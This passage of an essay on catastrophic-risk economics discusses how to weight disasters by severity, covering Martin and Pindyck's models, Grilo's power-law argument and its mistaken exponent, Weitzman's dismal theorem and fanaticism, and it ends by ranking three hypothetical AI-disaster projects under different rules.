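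Later research casts doubt on whether the death toll explains people's reactions to accidents. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that an accident's impact on society depends greatly on what it seems to reveal about future danger. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people understand the risks of railways. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but had enormous consequences for the industry.

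In 2010, Christoph Rheinberger reported experiments in which people chose between risks with up to 100 possible deaths. Neither the public nor hazard experts showed the expected aversion to large accidents. These results are evidence against using public preferences to justify writing such an aversion into safety rules. They are much weaker evidence about disasters with millions of victims, which might destroy institutions that the survivors need.

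### Several catastrophes at once

Analysts usually weight one hazard at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can lead to bad decisions when the hazards are large enough to affect the whole economy. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove the risk. The cost is a permanent tax on consumption, and because each tax makes people poorer, the next one reduces their welfare more.

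Their model also includes a coefficient η for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. Suppose that η is 2 and society faces ten identical catastrophes. It would pay 20% of consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 12%. Judged separately, all ten projects are worthwhile. But in this model, averting m of them is equivalent to multiplying consumption by

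(1 + 0.25m) × 0.88^m

The 0.25 comes from the willingness to pay, since 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25. Averting one catastrophe is as good as a 10% rise in consumption, and averting four is as good as a 20% rise. Beyond four, the benefit shrinks, and averting all ten leaves society about 3% worse off than averting none.

Martin and Pindyck give a stranger example with three catastrophes. Averting any one of them is worth the cost, but the benefit exceeds the cost by much more for the first than for the other two. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. But if it can avert more than one, the best policy is to avert the other two and not the first.

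The problem disappears when the projects are small compared with the economy, because paying for one then hardly changes the value of money spent on another. An organisation dividing a few million dollars between AI safety projects can therefore estimate each project's benefits separately and add them up, but a government considering spending a tenth of national income could not.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) extend the model to disasters that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They use the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Most estimates of it are between 3 and 10 times a person's average lifetime income. They conclude that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to avert major pandemics. Part of that figure reflects the background threat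 of economic disasters, which makes every other loss harder to bear.

Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of valuation in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their package of measures would cost the United States up to $400 billion and reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 330 million, that would save 330,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $1.2 million each. American agencies value a statistical life at around ten times as much, so the package would pass the test they already apply to road safety.

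The calculation doesn't need a casualty threshold, but it depends on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction, which nobody can measure. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, the cost per life would be about $12 million, and the package would barely break even.

### Does expected value fall as severity rises?

Vasco Grilo, who estimated the risk of extinction from conflict, argues that saving lives in normal times does more for the long-term future than saving them in catastrophes. He allows that a life matters more when few people are left. If nine tenths of humanity die in a year, the starting population is ten times the final one, and he counts each life saved as ten times as valuable. But he assumes that this ratio follows a power law, so large values are unlikely.

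The expected value per unit of R is then proportional to R^(−a), as with deaths under a power law, so it falls as R rises. Grilo concludes that the low probability of extreme losses outweighs the greater value of each life.

He is right that the probability of an event matters as well as its size. One report he criticises argued that, all else being equal, preventing a nuclear war that kills a billion people would be 10,000 times as effective as preventing a terrorist attack that kills 100,000, but all else isn't equal if the war is much less likely than the attack.

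However, Grilo's calculation for wars treats the mean of 1.60 from *How bad could a war get* as a tail exponent, when it is a density exponent. The confusion arose because the sentence that gives the figure is missing a symbol, and a reader suggested in a comment that the missing words were "tail index". The formula elsewhere in the post shows that the figure describes the density. The tail exponent is therefore 0.60, and expected deaths increase by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold band of severity. With Grilo's reading, they would fall by three quarters.

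In the comments on Grilo's argument, a reader compared preventing wars that kill 10 to 100 people with preventing wars that kill 100,000 to a million. Using an exponent of 1.6, Grilo calculated that preventing the small wars would be 251 times as valuable. With the correct exponent of 0.6, preventing the same proportion of the large wars is about 40 times as valuable as preventing the small ones. The reader suspected that Grilo's answer was wrong because wars between great powers caused so many of the twentieth century's military deaths, but nobody identified the mistaken exponent in the 25 comments. Grilo's own totals in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* also favor preventing the large wars, since the deadliest years account for nearly all expected conflict deaths.

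Grilo's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the war figures. He also derived an exponent from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its most accurate forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 9.05%, and the chance of extinction at 1%. These forecasts imply an exponent of 0.153 for R. The value per unit of R falls by about two thirds when R grows a thousandfold, but the value per tenfold band rises about sevenfold from one band to the next, just as expected deaths per band rise for wars. With his own lower estimate of extinction risk, the exponent is 0.313 and the value still rises nearly fivefold per band. If he is right about the distribution, most of the expected value of saving lives comes from the worst catastrophes.

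Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a different objection, that a power law in R makes extinction almost impossible by assumption. A dragon king, an event produced by a separate mechanism, could be far more likely than the curve implies. He thinks powerful new technology could create such a mechanism, and that worrying about this is prudent as long as nobody can rule it out.

Grilo replied that real tails can also fall faster than a power law. In his data on conflict, the curve is flatter than a power law between about 0.01% and 0.1% of humanity killed, and much steeper beyond that. He accepted that dragon kings were possible, but said that assuming they were large enough to reverse his result amounted to assuming the conclusion. Cotton-Barratt's objection would matter more if Grilo's result held under the power law. But under the power law the value per band already rises, so a dragon king would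 only strengthen the case for attending to the largest catastrophes.

The two also disagreed about how to divide spending among preventing disasters, stopping them from spreading and helping people survive them. Cotton-Barratt had recommended substantial investment in all three, because halving the chance of failure at any one stage halves the chance of extinction. Grilo would spend most of the money on prevention. Cotton-Barratt agreed that society should lean towards preventing disasters and stopping their spread, since these also protect things other than humanity's survival.

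### When the least known events decide the answer

If expected deaths rise with each tenfold band, any weighting that grows at least as fast as the death toll gives most of the weight to events that have never happened. In the example with Clauset's exponent for wars, the band just below the population ceiling accounted for 66% of expected deaths. Weighting by N^1.2 raises its share to 79%, and weighting by N² raises it to 97%. Smooth weighting therefore avoids cut points, but its result depends mainly on a guess about how the tail ends.

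In some models the calculation gives no finite answer. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. Suppose a disaster reduces consumption to 1/z of its normal level, and the chance of a fall at least that deep is proportional to z^(−b). In the standard economic model with η above 1, the loss of welfare grows in proportion to z^(η−1). Each tenfold step in z therefore contributes 10^(η−1−b) times as much expected loss as the step before. If η is 3 and b is 1, every step contributes ten times as much as the last, and the total is infinite. Martin and Pindyck's model also gives a finite answer only if very deep falls in consumption are rare enough.

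In Weitzman's theorem, the forecast can have a heavy tail even if the climate itself does not. Someone who estimates the spread of a bell curve from limited data has to allow for the true spread being much larger, and averaging over these possibilities gives the forecast a heavy tail. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss means society should give up almost everything it has for a tiny reduction in the risk. Most economists instead regard this implication as a reason to doubt the model at extremely low levels of consumption.

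Death tolls can't produce an infinite total because the population is finite. But a weighting that includes future generations isn't limited to such a low number, and may still give enormous importance to very small probabilities. If V is 10^16, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion is ten times as good as saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any certain benefit, it prefers a tiny chance of some sufficiently large benefit.

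One remedy is a weighting with an upper limit. Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch proposed a bounded measure of welfare for consumption, and a simple version for deaths is

W(N) = N / (1 + N/B)

Small disasters count almost in proportion to their death tolls, and no disaster counts for more than B. If B is 10 million, the death of everyone counts as only twice as bad as the death of 10 million people, which hardly anyone believes. The bound also brings back a special size. With the exponent for wars, the total weight of each band rises until death tolls are near B and then falls, so the events that matter most are the ones close to whatever limit the analyst chose.

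Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the difficulty is general. Suppose a person can repeatedly exchange a benefit for a vastly larger one at a very slightly lower probability. Each exchange looks attractive, but after enough of them the person has given up a guaranteed benefit for a negligible chance of an enormous one. To avoid this, the person must either refuse one of the exchanges, however large the gain, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who uses a bounded weighting will refuse an exchange at some point. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are bad enough to justify accepting fanaticism.

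In practice, estimating the probabilities may be a bigger problem than the theory. A donor who accepts fanaticism still has to know whether a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion or raises it by the same amount, and there is rarely enough evidence to tell.

### Three projects compared

The three imaginary AI disasters were a poisoned water supply that kills 60 people, a virus that kills 60 million and an AI takeover that kills all 8.3 billion. Three hypothetical projects cost the same, and each targets one of these disasters. Over ten years, the water project would prevent ten poisonings. The virus project would reduce the chance of the epidemic by 1 in 50,000, and the takeover project would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 20 million.

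| Rule | Water project | Virus project | Takeover project | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction line: reduction in the chance of extinction | 0 | 0 | 1 in 20 million | Takeover, then the other two equal |
| Threshold of more than 50 deaths: qualifying events prevented | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.00000005 | Water, virus, takeover |
| Expected deaths prevented | 600 | 1,200 | 415 | Virus, water, takeover |
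| Expected deaths plus non-recovery, with V = 130 billion | 600 | 1,200 | 6,900 | Takeover, virus, water |

The last row assumes that humanity would certainly recover from the virus. If the epidemic had a 0.22% chance of ending humanity's future, the virus project and the takeover project would rank equally.

Each rule gives a different ranking. The threshold ranks the water project first because a poisoning that barely qualifies counts as much as extinction. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths would reduce the water project's score to zero and put the virus project first. The extinction line would rank the takeover project first even if that project reduced the risk by only one in a trillion and so saved less than a hundredth of a life in expectation among people now alive.

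The smooth weightings avoid both results, but they require much better estimates. If the takeover project reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 6 million instead of 1 in 20 million, it would rank first on expected deaths as well. No known method can measure such a small chance to within a factor of three. The water project's effect would be much easier to check, since investigators could compare the number of poisonings before and after it began.

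Real projects also affect more than one severity. Suppose the virus project reduces the chance of any epidemic with at least 60 million deaths by 1 in 50,000, and severities above that level follow a power law with Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.62. Under the hard cut-off, about 5% of those epidemics would kill everyone. The project would then reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.1 million, nearly 20 times as much as the takeover project. Under the soft cut-off, it would reduce the chance of leaving fewer than 100 survivors by only about 1 in 86 billion. Even someone who cared only about extinction would therefore need to know which cut-off applies before choosing between the two projects.
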